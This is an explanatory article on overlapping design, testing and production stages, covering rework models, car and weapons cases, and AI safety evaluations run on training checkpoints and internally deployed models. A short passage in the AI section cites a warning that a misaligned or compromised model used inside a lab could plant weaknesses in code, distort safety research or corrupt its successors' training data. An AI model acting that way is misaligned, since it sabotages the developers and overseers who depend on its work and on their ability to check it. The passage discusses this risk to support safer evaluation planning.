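# Overlapping design and testing: time saved, rework, and AI safety evaluation

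## What it means to overlap design, testing and use

Most projects that make something new run in stages. People decide what the thing should do, design it, test it, make it and put it to use, and each stage builds on the results of the one before. Overlap means starting a stage before the previous one has finished. Companies overlap stages to finish sooner, but the later stage is then based on information that may still change. When it changes, people have to redo some of their work.

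Makers of cars, engines and weapons have faced this trade-off for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face it too, when they test a model for dangerous behaviour while training it or while their staff are already using it.

### Planning a kitchen before the walls are up

An executive at a German car maker studied in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) compared designing a car to building a house. Waiting until the walls are up to plan the kitchen would take too long, but a kitchen planner who starts from the architect's early floor plans will probably have to plan the kitchen twice.

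The architect's work is the upstream stage, which supplies information, and the kitchen planner's work is the downstream stage, which uses it. The early floor plans are preliminary information, meaning upstream results that the architect passes on before they are final. Suppose the planner orders a large refrigerator and the architect then moves a wall. The refrigerator no longer fits, and the planner has to redraw the cabinets around a smaller one. Redrawing the cabinets is rework, which means doing work again because the first version was wrong or relied on information that changed. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier research in which rework took up to half of a project's engineering capacity.

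The planner can easily go wrong in two ways. One is to treat the early plans as final, which leads to rework when the architect changes them. The other is to refuse any plan that the architect might still change, which avoids the rework but loses all the time that overlap could have saved. The executive complained that the company's own "kitchen planners" expected the same finished plans as before, only six months earlier.

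Many companies put a gate between stages, a review that a project must pass before the next stage can begin. The owner of the house, for example, might not let anyone order kitchen units until a surveyor has approved the walls. Tahera, Earl and Eckert (2017) note in *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design* that a company may use looser reviews early on, when there is still time to catch a mistake, and stricter ones close to release.

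### Where concurrent engineering came from

Much of the early evidence comes from car makers. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) compared 29 projects at 20 companies in Japan, Europe and the United States. The Japanese projects averaged about 43 months from first concept to sale, and the American and European ones about 62. Japanese engineers also overlapped more of their work. They began designing the dies, the heavy tools that press body panels into shape, before the first prototype was complete, while American and European engineers waited until it was finished.

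American projects overlapped their stages more than European ones did but took just as long, so overlap alone doesn't explain why Japanese projects were faster. Half of the American projects reached the market late, compared with a sixth of the Japanese ones. Clark and colleagues attribute this to how engineers communicated. In what they call batch communication, the upstream group hands over everything at the end, so a downstream group that starts early has to guess. In dialogue, the upstream group releases its results bit by bit and the downstream group responds with its own. American companies overlapped their stages but communicated in batches, and changes made up 30 to 50 percent of the cost of their body dies, compared with 10 to 20 percent in Japan.

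This evidence is only suggestive. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successful ones. Clark and colleagues also attributed 30 to 40 percent of the raw Japanese advantage to differences in the kinds of cars and in how much of the work suppliers did.

By the late 1980s American industry called this way of working concurrent engineering. The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its contractors should adopt it, and asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, to look into the claims. *The Role of Concurrent Engineering in Weapons System Acquisition* (Winner, Pennell and colleagues, 1988) defines the practice as designing a product together with the processes for making and supporting it, from the outset. Companies told Winner and colleagues that development times had been cut by as much as 40 to 60 percent. The team took these figures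 at face value and warns that its case studies are not an unbiased measurement of costs and benefits.

They also write that concurrent engineering does not include starting mass production of an item before its tests are complete, a practice they call "very risky".

The Pentagon had been overlapping development and production for years, under the name "concurrency". *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the US Congress, classes 13 of 31 major weapons programmes as highly concurrent. The practice was normal in wartime. In the First World War, for example, the US Navy developed and produced depth charges within four months. Peacetime policy changed repeatedly. The Pentagon encouraged concurrency in the 1960s, then turned to "fly before buy" after a run of troubled programmes. In 1977 its own advisers told it that weapons now took too long, and in 1986 a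 presidential commission recommended a return to testing prototypes first.

### When overlap saves time

In this example, the upstream stage is a test and the downstream stage is the redesign that responds to its results. In the notation of Tahera and colleagues, who studied a British maker of diesel engines, the test lasts d_t and the redesign lasts d_d. Done one after the other, they take d_t + d_d.

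Now let the redesign begin early, at a time d_e after the start of the test. Some of the later test results will contradict what the designers assumed, and putting that right takes an extra d_x of rework. The whole job now takes d_e + d_d + d_x. The redesign time d_d appears in both totals and cancels out, so overlap saves time only if

d_e + d_x < d_t

Suppose a test lasts 10 weeks and the redesign 8, for a total of 18 weeks in sequence. The team starts the redesign after 4 weeks of testing, and the late results add 3 weeks of rework. Then d_e + d_x is 7, which is less than 10, and the job ends in week 15, three weeks sooner. With 7 weeks of rework, the sum would be 11 and the job would end in week 19, a week later than in sequence. The break-even point is 6 weeks of rework, which equals the head start on the redesign.

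The longer designers wait before starting the redesign, the more test results they have and the less rework they tend to face. If they wait until the test is over, there is no rework from overlap, but also no head start. How fast rework falls as they wait depends on evolution and sensitivity, the two variables in the model from *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997). Evolution is how early the upstream information comes close to its final value, and sensitivity is how much downstream work a given change forces people to redo.

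The inequality covers only calendar time. In the good case above, the project finished 3 weeks sooner but had to pay for 11 weeks of design work instead of 8. The inequality also assumes that the redesign is still going on when the test ends. If the redesign were very short, the team would finish it before the last results arrived and have to wait for them, so the real saving would be smaller than the formula gives.

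A more serious gap is that d_x covers only the rework people know they have to do. If the test misses a fault, or a late result never reaches the designers, d_x is small and the schedule looks excellent, but the fault stays in the product. Once the product is released or in use, the fault is an escaped error, and the sum doesn't include the work of repairing it. A project can therefore satisfy the inequality just by finding the fault later.

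### Design narrows a value, a test reveals one

So far the upstream stage could have been anything that produces information, but it matters whether it is a design or a test.

Designers refine their estimates as a project progresses. An engineer may first expect a car to weigh around 3,000 pounds and later know that it weighs 3,126. In between, the range of likely weights narrows, and people whose work depends on the design can plan for that range, for example by picking brakes that could handle a somewhat heavier car.

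Testers measure what is already there rather than refining a value in this way. Tahera and colleagues give the example of an engine that its designers expected to produce between 190 and 195 kilowatts at 2,200 revolutions a minute, give or take 2. If the power measured on the test bed falls outside the expected range, the design has a flaw, and the designers learn how much they have to change from the gap between the expected and measured values (the "deviation").

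This makes a half-finished test hard to build on. Engineers have some idea of how far off a half-finished design may still be, but they have no similar guide for a door hinge that has survived 50,000 of a planned 100,000 openings, because it may crack at 90,000. Visible wear at 50,000 would be a useful warning, and engineers who have tested many similar hinges can often predict the rest of the run. But the absence of failure so far is weaker evidence than a design range that has been shrinking for months, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

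### Testing early and committing early

People use the phrase "overlapping design and testing" for two different practices. Both appear on a project chart as two bars that run side by side for part of their length, but they differ in which activity provides input to the other.

The first practice is early testing, which means testing a design before it is finished. The design is upstream and the test is downstream. For example, a car maker might crash a prototype whose doors will still change. If the doors change enough, the crash result no longer holds for the car that customers will buy, and the engineers have to build and crash another prototype. The loss can be limited to the wasted test if somebody notices that the result is out of date. Otherwise, the company relies on a passing result for a design that it has since changed.

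The second is early commitment, in which people go on to develop, produce or use something while its tests are still running. Here the test is upstream, as in the inequality above. If the test reveals a fault, everything built in the meantime already has it, and each unit adds to the cost of repair.

The weapons programmes that Glass describes are cases of early commitment. The US Army began producing the DIVAD anti-aircraft gun well before it had finished testing it. The tests then raised doubts about the gun's performance, especially at long range, and the programme ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns. The B-1B bomber received approval for production about three years before its development tests were due to end. Serious problems with its defensive electronics emerged several years into production, though Glass says only that concurrency may have caused or worsened some of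 them. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field tests began, but the missile met its most important goals without major delays or cost increases.

Glass also looked for a general pattern in 14 weapons from the 1970s. He measured concurrency as the share of the first round of realistic field testing that was planned for after approval for production. More concurrent programmes tended to overrun their budgets more, but the correlation was modest (0.38), and concurrency had hardly any correlation with delays (0.12). The sample was small, and Glass compared each programme with its own original plan because nobody had drawn up a slower, sequential plan for the same weapon. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether waiting would have been better.

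A single project often tests early and commits early. For example, a team might freeze version 3 of a design, send it for testing and start on version 4. The team is testing early because the design will have changed by the time the results arrive, and committing early because version 4 inherits any faults in version 3.

### The same two practices with an AI model

That last case is close to the normal situation in AI. To train a model, a developer runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, over weeks or months, so that its outputs score better on some measure. Along the way the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A safety evaluation is a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and harmful behavior, such as deceiving users.

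Early testing, for an AI model, means running safety evaluations on checkpoints while training continues. It can warn the developer while there is still time to prepare safeguards. As with the crashed prototype, a result from the checkpoint may not hold for the finished version, because further training changes the model. These changes are also somewhat harder to predict than changes to a car's design. An engineer refines a car towards a specified weight, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it, so further training may change the model in ways they did not expect.

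One way for a developer to commit early is to train a model further before the evaluations of the current version are complete. Any bad habit in that version may then carry over into the next. Developers sometimes wait instead. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations.

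The other form is to start using the model inside the company. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead apply the term to models that do privileged tasks inside a laboratory, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if outsiders can use the same model. Because overlap depends on timing, internal deployment here means use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems before public release. Anthropic, for example, said its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues).

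A company can withdraw a faulty model from its staff much faster than an army can refit an anti-aircraft gun, but the code the model has written and the data it has produced remain. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with bad aims, or one that an attacker had compromised, could plant weaknesses in code, distort safety research or corrupt the training data of its successors. Someone would then have to find and check everything the model had produced, and this rework is hard to estimate in advance.

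Internal use can also reveal faults, which complicates any rule that testing must come first. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited use by its staff exposed failures its existing tests had missed. It then paused access and wrote new tests.

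## Mathematical models of how much to overlap

The inequality d_e + d_x < d_t shows whether a plan saves time, but not which plan is best. To find the best moment to start the downstream stage, a manager needs to know how quickly rework grows as the start moves earlier. In the 1990s several management scientists built models to work this out. Later researchers still disagree about whether a project can overlap its stages too much.

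### Evolution and sensitivity

In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney describe preliminary information as a range, such as the likely depths of a car door handle, which narrows to a single number as the designers work. Evolution is the speed of this narrowing. It is fast if the designers rule out most of the range early, and slow if they still make major changes near the end.

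They measure sensitivity by how long the downstream team needs to adapt its work to a given upstream change. For the door, the downstream team might be the engineers who design the dies for the outer panel. Sensitivity is low if they can adapt to a change of a few millimetres within a day, and high if the same change forces them to redraw most of a die.

Suppose the die designers start halfway through the door design, with a provisional depth for the handle. Once they have the final depth, they adjust the die in a second pass, which is the rework d_x. This pass takes longer if evolution is slow, because the provisional depth is further from the final one, or if sensitivity is high, because even a small correction takes a lot of work.

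The die designers could also ask for an update along the way, which might make the final correction smaller but would add another pass. The model calculates how many times to send information downstream, and when to start each pass, to finish the project soonest. Krishnan and colleagues applied their approach to car doors and electronic pagers.

Companies often can't quantify evolution and sensitivity, so Krishnan and colleagues also give rougher advice that matches a type of overlap to each of four situations.

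| Upstream evolution | Downstream sensitivity | Type of overlap | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Low | Iterative | Start from preliminary information and revise the work as it changes |
| Fast | High | Preemptive | Fix the upstream information early, then start |
| Fast | Low | Distributive | Start from preliminary information, and also fix it early |
| Slow | High | Divisive | Split the upstream information and pass on any part that can be final early; otherwise work in sequence |

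In the kitchen example, iterative overlap means that the planner sketches a layout from the early floor plans and redraws it whenever the architect moves a wall. This works as long as redrawing takes little work. Once the planner has ordered made-to-measure units, moving a wall is expensive, and preemptive overlap is safer. The architect then commits to the kitchen walls early and does not move them, even if a better position turns up later and the house ends up slightly worse. That loss is small when evolution is fast, because the early position is already close to the best one, but when evolution is slow, committing early is little better than guessing.

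Distributive overlap suits the easiest situation, in which the plans settle quickly and the planner can easily correct whatever still changes. Divisive overlap suits the hardest situation, in which neither is true. The architect might finalise only the position of the water pipes, so that the planner can at least place the sink. If the architect can't finalise any part of the plans early, the planner should wait.

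Lin (2008), in *Modeling and Analyzing Concurrent Processes for Project Performance Improvement*, objects that this advice covers only extreme cases, where the right choice is fairly obvious anyway. Most projects fall in between, and their managers still need to know how many weeks to overlap.

### Making work easier to overlap

Evolution and sensitivity depend partly on how people organise the work. *Strategies for overlapping dependent design activities* (Bogus, Molenaar and Diekmann, 2006) draws on earlier research and 16 interviews with designers of roads, water treatment plants and building services to identify what makes a design easy or hard to overlap.

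A design evolves slowly if the designers compare many alternatives, must satisfy many physical constraints, or must wait for a client's review or a supplier's data. It evolves quickly if they can use standard parts and methods. Downstream work is sensitive if it is already close to a limit, if it depends heavily on one upstream number, or if its parts are so closely linked that a change in one spreads to the rest.

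Some of the methods that Bogus and colleagues collected speed up evolution. Highway engineers, for example, fix the design criteria for a bridge early, or use standard girders instead of working out the best girder for each bridge. Other methods reduce sensitivity. Engineers who don't yet know how much rainwater a road will shed can specify a larger drainage pipe than they expect to need, so that the pipe is still large enough if the estimate rises a little. Toyota's engineers go further and develop several designs of a component in parallel, while the people working on neighbouring components do the same. They gradually drop the designs that don't fit together or fail tests.

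These methods all have drawbacks. A larger pipe is more expensive, and if it is still too small, the redesign can take up all the time gained by starting early. Developing several designs takes more engineering hours than developing one. Interviews can show that engineers use these methods, but not how much time each one saves.

### When late changes cost more

Preliminary information can also be exact but wrong. An architect's early plan might put a wall exactly four metres from the window, and next month's plan might put it at 3.6. *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998) bases its model on changes of this kind. Terwiesch and colleagues later treated precision and stability as separate properties of preliminary information.

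In the model, upstream changes arrive at random, at an average rate of m a week, though the rate can vary over the project. Most changes come early in the upstream stage if evolution is fast and late if it is slow, but the expected total is the same.

An upstream change also causes more rework the later the downstream team learns of it. If the team learns of it t weeks after starting, the rework takes kt weeks, where k measures how strongly the downstream work depends on upstream information. With k = 0.1, the rework takes one working day if the team learns of the change after two weeks, and one week if it learns after ten.

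The following calculation is a simplified version that doesn't appear in the paper. It ignores the time people spend telling each other about changes, and lets changes arrive at a constant rate. Suppose the downstream team starts x weeks before the upstream stage ends. It gains x weeks. Over those weeks it can expect mx changes, and when a change arrives the team has on average been working for x/2 weeks, so the average repair takes kx/2 weeks. The net saving is therefore

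x − mkx²/2

The gain grows in proportion to the overlap, and the rework grows with its square, so a short overlap adds little rework. The net saving is largest at x = 1/(mk), where one more week of overlap would add one more week of rework. At x = 2/(mk) the rework equals the gain, and any longer overlap loses time.

In a calm project with one change every two weeks (m = 0.5) and k = 0.25, the best overlap is eight weeks, which causes four weeks of rework and saves a net four weeks. In a turbulent project with one change every week (m = 1) and k = 0.5, the best overlap is two weeks, which saves a net one week. An eight-week overlap in the turbulent project would cause 16 weeks of rework, and the project would finish eight weeks later than with no overlap.

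These are averages, and because changes arrive at random, any one project may finish earlier or later. Loch and Terwiesch found in simulations that completion times become less predictable as overlap increases. A company that has promised a delivery date might therefore want less overlap than the formula gives.

### Meetings and preparation

Until the downstream team hears about a change, it keeps building on the old information, and the repair grows. Frequent meetings prevent this, but they take time. Loch and Terwiesch count any other fixed work needed to take in a batch of changes in the same way, such as lifting a die out of its press before recutting it, or recompiling and testing a program.

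Suppose a meeting takes s weeks and the teams meet after every n changes. They then hold m/n meetings a week, which costs them sm/n weeks of work. Meanwhile (n − 1)/2 changes are waiting on average, and each becomes k weeks more expensive with every week that passes, which adds k(n − 1)/2. The sum of the two costs is smallest at

n = √(2sm/k)

In Loch and Terwiesch's numerical example, one change arrives each week, k is 0.09 and a meeting takes three working days. The formula gives 3.7, so the teams should meet after about every fourth change. They should meet immediately after that change, since waiting makes the repairs bigger. Because of the square root, doubling the number of changes requires only about 40 percent more meetings.

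Loch and Terwiesch first work out the best pattern of meetings, then look for the best overlap. Greater uncertainty (a higher m) and greater dependence (a higher k) both reduce it, as in the simplified calculation. Slower evolution always reduces the best overlap if communication takes no time, but can increase it if communication does take time.

Their example has two stages of ten weeks each, which take 20 weeks in sequence. The best plan overlaps about 84 percent of the downstream stage when changes come mostly early, 78 percent when they are spread evenly, and 100 percent when they come mostly late. By their formula, the project then takes roughly 15, 17 and 19 weeks respectively, so the case with the most overlap saves the least time.

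The jump comes from the communication that overlap requires. If changes are concentrated in the last weeks of the upstream stage, even a short overlap includes those weeks and requires many meetings. Starting the downstream stage earlier extends the overlap back into a period with little to discuss, so the extra weeks add relatively few meetings.

Loch and Terwiesch conclude that a company that increases its overlap in small steps can get stuck. In the example with late changes, moving a little beyond half overlap makes the project slower, and only going all the way to full overlap makes it faster again. By their formula, however, full overlap is only slightly faster than half overlap, and it involves nearly nine weeks of rework and meetings, compared with less than four. A company that had to pay for those weeks would be better off staying at half overlap.

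Teams can also prevent changes by preparing together before the project starts, for instance by agreeing on a list of approved parts. In the model, each preparatory meeting takes time and cuts the remaining rate of changes by the same proportion, so the tenth meeting achieves much less than the first. Loch and Terwiesch find that, when changes arrive at a constant rate, a project should either prepare thoroughly and overlap fully or skip preparation and work in sequence, rather than do a moderate amount of both. The one exception is a project predictable enough to overlap safely without preparation.

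Preparation that prevents changes makes a longer overlap worthwhile, and a longer overlap makes that preparation more valuable. If separate departments decide on preparation and overlap, the project can stay slow even though each department responds sensibly to the other. The engineers see preparation as a waste of time because the schedule contains no overlap, and the project managers see overlap as too risky because nobody prepares.

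Managers should probably not take the all-or-nothing advice literally, since it depends on the simple formulas. Loch and Terwiesch report that the case for extremes weakens if the rework caused by a change grows faster than in proportion to the time already worked. The more general point, that managers should decide on overlap and communication together, doesn't depend on such details. It also fits what Clark and colleagues saw in the American car projects that overlapped their stages but still exchanged information in batches.

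### Reviews, money and deadlines

In the models described so far, information flows only downstream. But designers of a product and designers of its manufacturing process often need each other's results. In *Optimal Timing of Reviews in Concurrent Design for Manufacturability*, Ha and Porteus (1995) ask how often two such teams should stop for a review.

In their model, a review gives the process designers enough information to work in parallel with the product designers, and it reveals flaws in the product design soon after they arise. For example, if the product designers give a casing a shape that no mould can produce, and a review finds the problem the same week, they have to redraw the casing. If the review comes two months later, they may also have to redo everything they have since fitted around it. But each review takes time to prepare. Ha and Porteus look for the schedule of reviews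 that balances these benefits against the preparation time and completes the project soonest.

In this model, unlike the others, overlap exposes mistakes as well as saving time, because the process designers examine the design while it is still easy to change. If the two teams worked in sequence, nobody would look at the casing from the mould maker's point of view until the product designers had finished.

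All these calculations minimise time. Roemer, Ahmadi and Wang (2000) point out in *Time-cost trade-offs in overlapped product development* that overlap usually needs extra resources, and give an algorithm for deciding how much overlap is worth paying for in a multi-stage project.

In the calm project, the fastest schedule has eight weeks of overlap, which saves four weeks and adds four weeks of rework. Four weeks of overlap would save three weeks and add only one week of rework. The second four weeks of overlap save one more week but add three weeks of rework. If a week saved is worth v to the company and a week of rework costs c, the best overlap is v/(v + c) times the overlap that saves the most time, or half of it if v and c are equal.

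A company can also save time by putting more people or equipment on a stage, which project managers call crashing. Roemer and Ahmadi (2004) describe their model in *Concurrent Crashing and Overlapping in Product Development* as the first formal one to cover crashing and overlap together. The two affect each other. For example, if extra die designers finish in three weeks instead of six, less downstream work is left to overlap.

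The algorithm of Roemer and colleagues requires engineers to estimate how much rework each amount of overlap will cause. Lin doubts that engineers can do this and suggests that companies use their records of past design changes instead. That is more realistic for a mobile phone maker, which designs similar products every year, than for a team building a new kind of product.

Some projects must finish by a fixed date, even if the product is worse for it. In *Performance of Coupled Product Development Activities with a Deadline*, Joglekar, Yassine and colleagues model two tasks that share a fixed pool of engineers and must end by a set date. They measure performance by how well the product meets its requirements, such as the speed of a processor or the number of bugs removed from a program. Work on either task improves that task but damages the other by making some of its work obsolete. The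 best plan may be to do the tasks in sequence, to overlap them or to do both side by side throughout, depending on how productive the engineers are and how much their work on one task damages the other.

### Can more overlap make a project longer?

According to Lin's *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development*, Roemer and colleagues proved that more overlap always shortens a project if coordination takes no time. In Loch and Terwiesch's model, too much overlap lengthens a project even when communication is instantaneous. The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about rework.

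An extra week of overlap shortens a project if it adds less than a week of rework. In the simplified calculation above, each extra week adds more rework than the one before, and beyond x = 1/(mk) an extra week adds more than a week of rework. Total rework has no upper limit in this calculation, and in the turbulent project, eight weeks of work on preliminary information led to 16 weeks of repairs.

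That can happen. A team may redo the same part several times, and a repair can be slower than the original job, as when someone has to weld and recut a finished die. But in other kinds of work the most that a team can lose is what it has already done. Suppose that each change wipes out a share k of whatever is finished at that moment, and the team carries on from there at its normal speed. The amount of work still standing after x weeks of overlap is then, on average,

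(1 − e^(−mkx))/(mk)

This is also the time saved, and it can't be negative. In the turbulent project, an eight-week overlap now saves almost two weeks instead of losing eight. A longer overlap always saves slightly more, but never more than two weeks. In the calm project, an eight-week overlap saves about five weeks, and the limit is eight weeks.

A small difference in how a model calculates rework can reverse the advice. The formula kt in Loch and Terwiesch counts the time since the downstream team began, regardless of how much work the team has finished. But a team that has spent most of two months on repairs has less finished work for the next change to spoil than one that has worked undisturbed. Lin criticises the model on this point. Loch and Terwiesch say that changes become harder to deal with as the work advances, but Lin argues that their mathematics doesn't capture this properly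 and leads to some wrong conclusions. In Lin's own model, finished downstream work grows steadily when upstream evolution is fast or even, but not necessarily when it is slow.

Even if the downstream team can lose no more than the work it has already done, overlap may not be worthwhile. To finish two weeks sooner, the team in the turbulent project works eight extra weeks and loses six of them. A company with other work for those people might prefer the slower schedule.

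Coordination can also lengthen a project by slowing the upstream stage. Lin simulated the development of a mobile phone whose designers worked in Shanghai while a supplier more than 1,000 kilometres away in Shenzhen made the moulds. The designers usually asked the supplier to start as soon as any information was available. The moulds were highly sensitive to changes. In one part with two slots, for example, altering one of the four dimensions could affect both slots.

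In the simulation, engineers handle coordination before any other work. If the supplier starts early, every later correction to the design affects moulds already under way. The designers then spend time coordinating with the supplier and have less time to fix the remaining errors in the phone. These errors stay in the design longer, so the supplier also gets the corrections later.

How much this matters depends on how long coordination takes. If the two companies could coordinate changes to all the mould work within 15 days, the best plan was to start the moulds immediately, but if they needed 25 days, it was to wait until day 16. These dates come from one project and its managers' and engineers' estimates, so they may not hold elsewhere. But the mechanism is plausible wherever the people finishing the upstream work also have to explain its changes to everyone downstream.

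A manager worried about overlapping too much should therefore check whether repairs can take longer than the original work and whether they need people who are still finishing the upstream stage. If neither is true, too much overlap wastes money but is unlikely to delay the project.

### Changes that nobody hears about

Loch and Terwiesch leave product quality out of their model. They assume that teams keep working until the product reaches the required standard, so a badly planned overlap causes only delay. To justify this, they point out that in 1996 the slower American car makers took more than twice as long as the fastest Japanese ones without making appreciably better cars. That is a fair reason to think that speed need not harm quality, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry will find all its mistakes.

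Lin's phone simulation similarly assumes that the company must fix all development errors before launch. Ha and Porteus consider flaws found late, but the penalty is again extra work. Joglekar and colleagues let quality vary, since a fixed deadline may leave bugs in the program, but in their model the manager can still see the product's quality and choose the best plan accordingly. Most of these models therefore measure rework in time or money and leave out faults that nobody finds.

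The turbulent project shows how much this can distort the result. An eight-week overlap brings an expected eight changes, which cause 16 weeks of rework and make the project eight weeks late. If the downstream team hears about only two of them, the expected rework falls to four weeks and the project appears to finish four weeks early. But the other six changes never reach the downstream work, so the product ships with parts that match an old design.

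## Overlapping tests with redesign: models and a diesel-engine case

Faults that nobody hears about stay in the product unless a test finds them. But Tahera and colleagues cite estimates that testing accounts for up to half the cost of developing a product. A company therefore has to decide how often to test, how many designs to test at once, and whether to continue the project while a test is running.

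### How often to test

Frequent tests, like the reviews in Ha and Porteus's model, find faults while they are still cheap to repair, but each test costs money. Thomke and Bell (2001) model this trade-off in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*. In the simplest version of their model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of one test.

A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that faults arise at a steady rate throughout a project, that each test finds every fault present, and that a fault becomes more expensive in proportion to the time it goes unnoticed. If the company tests only once, at the end, the average fault goes unnoticed for half the project. Call the total cost of these delays A. This is the avoidable cost, because constant testing would bring it down to zero. With n evenly spaced tests, the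 average fault waits only 1/n as long, so the delays cost A/n. If each test costs c, the company pays

A/n + cn

One more test saves about A/n² and costs c. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

n = √(A/c)

For example, if A is $900,000 and a test costs $100,000, the company should test three times. It then pays $300,000 for tests and $300,000 for faults found late. It would pay $1 million in total with either one test or nine. If each test cost a quarter as much, the company should run twice as many, and would spend half as much on testing as before.

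Real tests miss some problems. When each test is a more refined version of the one before, Thomke and Bell recommend a few high-fidelity tests, which closely resemble real use. When the tests find different problems independently of one another, a larger number of cheaper tests may work better.

Suppose a cheap test finds 60 percent of the faults in a design. A second cheap test that independently finds 60 percent of the rest brings the total to 84 percent. But if the second test can find only the kinds of fault that the first one finds, the total stays at 60 percent however often the company repeats it. It can be hard to tell which case applies. Two engine tests that look quite different may both miss a fault that appears only in freezing weather, because both take place in a warm laboratory.

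### Testing designs together or one at a time

Engineers often have several candidate designs and don't know which is best. They can test all of them at once, which is quick but wastes tests, or test one at a time and stop when they find the right one, which takes fewer tests but more time. In *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001) look for the cheapest mix of the two.

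A 1999 working paper by Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke with the same title gives the mathematics for a case where exactly one design is the best and a perfect test shows whether a given design is that one. The engineers should test the designs in batches, starting with the most promising, until they find the best one. The right number of batches depends on the cost of a test compared with the cost of waiting for results. Between the extremes of testing everything at once and testing one by one, it is roughly √(2Nc/w), where N is the number of designs, c the cost of a test and w the cost of the delay while a batch is being tested.

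Suppose a company has 12 equally promising shapes for the barrel of a door lock, and one of them is right. Each test costs $1,000, and each batch takes a week, which costs the company $4,000 in delay. Testing all 12 together costs $16,000. Testing them one at a time takes six and a half weeks and costs $32,500 on average. The best plan is to test eight, and then the other four if the right shape wasn't among the first eight. That costs $12,000 for the first batch and, one time in three, another $8,000, for an average of about $14,700. If a week's delay cost only $400, the best first batch would be three.

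Cheaper tests therefore favour larger batches, and faster tests favour smaller ones. Loch and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which used to make and test perhaps five to ten compounds at a time but moved to batches of hundreds or thousands when new methods made each test far cheaper. Computer simulation also made tests cheaper for car makers, but it returned results almost immediately, so engineers could learn from one test before choosing the next.

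The two versions of the paper reach opposite conclusions about imperfect tests. According to the working paper, unreliable tests make parallel testing more attractive. Engineers need more rounds of testing to become confident in a design, each round takes time, and testing several designs at once reduces the number of rounds. According to the abstract of the published article, parallel testing becomes less attractive when tests are noisy or take place in simulated conditions. The published result should take precedence. It holds possibly because a noisy test provides less information for the same money, so testing unlikely designs is more wasteful. Both effects seem real, and which one is larger may well depend on the costs, so a manager shouldn't treat either conclusion as a general rule.

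The structure of the product matters too. If a door has a separate latch and lock, with three possible latches and two possible locks, engineers can test the five options separately and at the same time. If one mechanism does both jobs, they may have to test all six combinations. The difference grows very quickly with the number of parts. With ten parts and ten options for each, there are 100 separate tests or ten billion combinations.

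### Starting the next stage before testing ends

Loch and colleagues leave open how far to overlap two tests when one depends on the other. Qian, Xie and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal testing strategies in overlapped design process*, study a closely related problem, in which a downstream stage begins while the upstream tests are still running. Their case is a Chinese company that designs mobile phones. The upstream stage is the phone's detailed design, the downstream stage is making the moulds for its parts, and each stage is followed by tests.

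The company has to choose how long to test the design, how soon after the start of those tests to begin the moulds, and how long to test the resulting phones. *Structuring NPD Processes* (Qian, 2009), a doctoral thesis on new product development, sets out the full model. The total cost includes delay, testing and rework on the moulds. Unlike most models of overlap, this one also counts faults that remain after the last test, adding a fixed sum for each.

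In the model, the tests find faults at a rate proportional to the number still left. After t days they have found

u(1 − e^(−bt))

of the u faults in the design. Qian fitted this curve to the average of five projects from 2006, counting each changed dimension of the phone as one fault, and got u = 52 and b = 0.23. The tests found 12 faults on the first day and 27 by the end of the third. By day 12, when testing usually ended, they had found 50.

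As in models without tests, starting the moulds a day earlier saves time if it adds less than a day of rework. Qian estimated that each design fault affects 1.3 percent of the mould work. Even with all 52 faults still undiscovered, each extra day of head start would add about 0.68 days of rework on average. Starting earlier therefore always saves time, and waiting makes sense only if delay costs little compared with rework.

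In practice, the company started the moulds only one or two days before the design tests ended. Qian concluded that the company should overlap the two stages much more once a day's delay cost about $1,000, even if every estimate in the model was wrong by 20 percent in the unfavourable direction.

The advice assumes that news of each fault reaches the mould makers immediately and at no cost. In Lin's phone simulation, slow coordination could make waiting the better choice. Qian applied the model to finished projects, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the company had followed the advice.

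### When to stop testing

Qian and colleagues also found that a company that overlaps its stages should test the upstream design for longer, and the downstream product for less time, than one that works in sequence. Each extra day of design testing holds up the moulds by a day when the stages run in sequence, but it delays the project much less when work on the moulds is already under way.

More upstream testing also leaves fewer faults to find later. According to the fitted curve, about three faults remained in the phone design after 12 days of testing. Each would affect around ten of the 740 mould-making tasks, so together they could spoil about 30. Qian recommended testing for longer.

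Downstream testing should stop when another day of it costs more than the faults it would find. If v is the cost of a day's delay, c the cost of a day's testing, b the share of the remaining faults that a day's testing finds, and q the cost of a fault that reaches customers, the best number of faults to leave in the product is

(v + c)/(bq)

For the phones, Qian put q at $3,000 and the cost of downstream testing at $1,100, presumably per day. The tests found about 2 percent of the remaining faults each day. The company should stop testing with about 35 faults left if a day's delay cost $1,000, and with about 100 left if it cost $5,000.

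So even a company that plans perfectly will release a product with known odds of failure, and it will release more faults when it is in a hurry. That is reasonable for phones, where a typical fault means a warranty repair, but it would be a bad rule for a product in which a single fault could be disastrous, because the formula uses one average cost for all faults.

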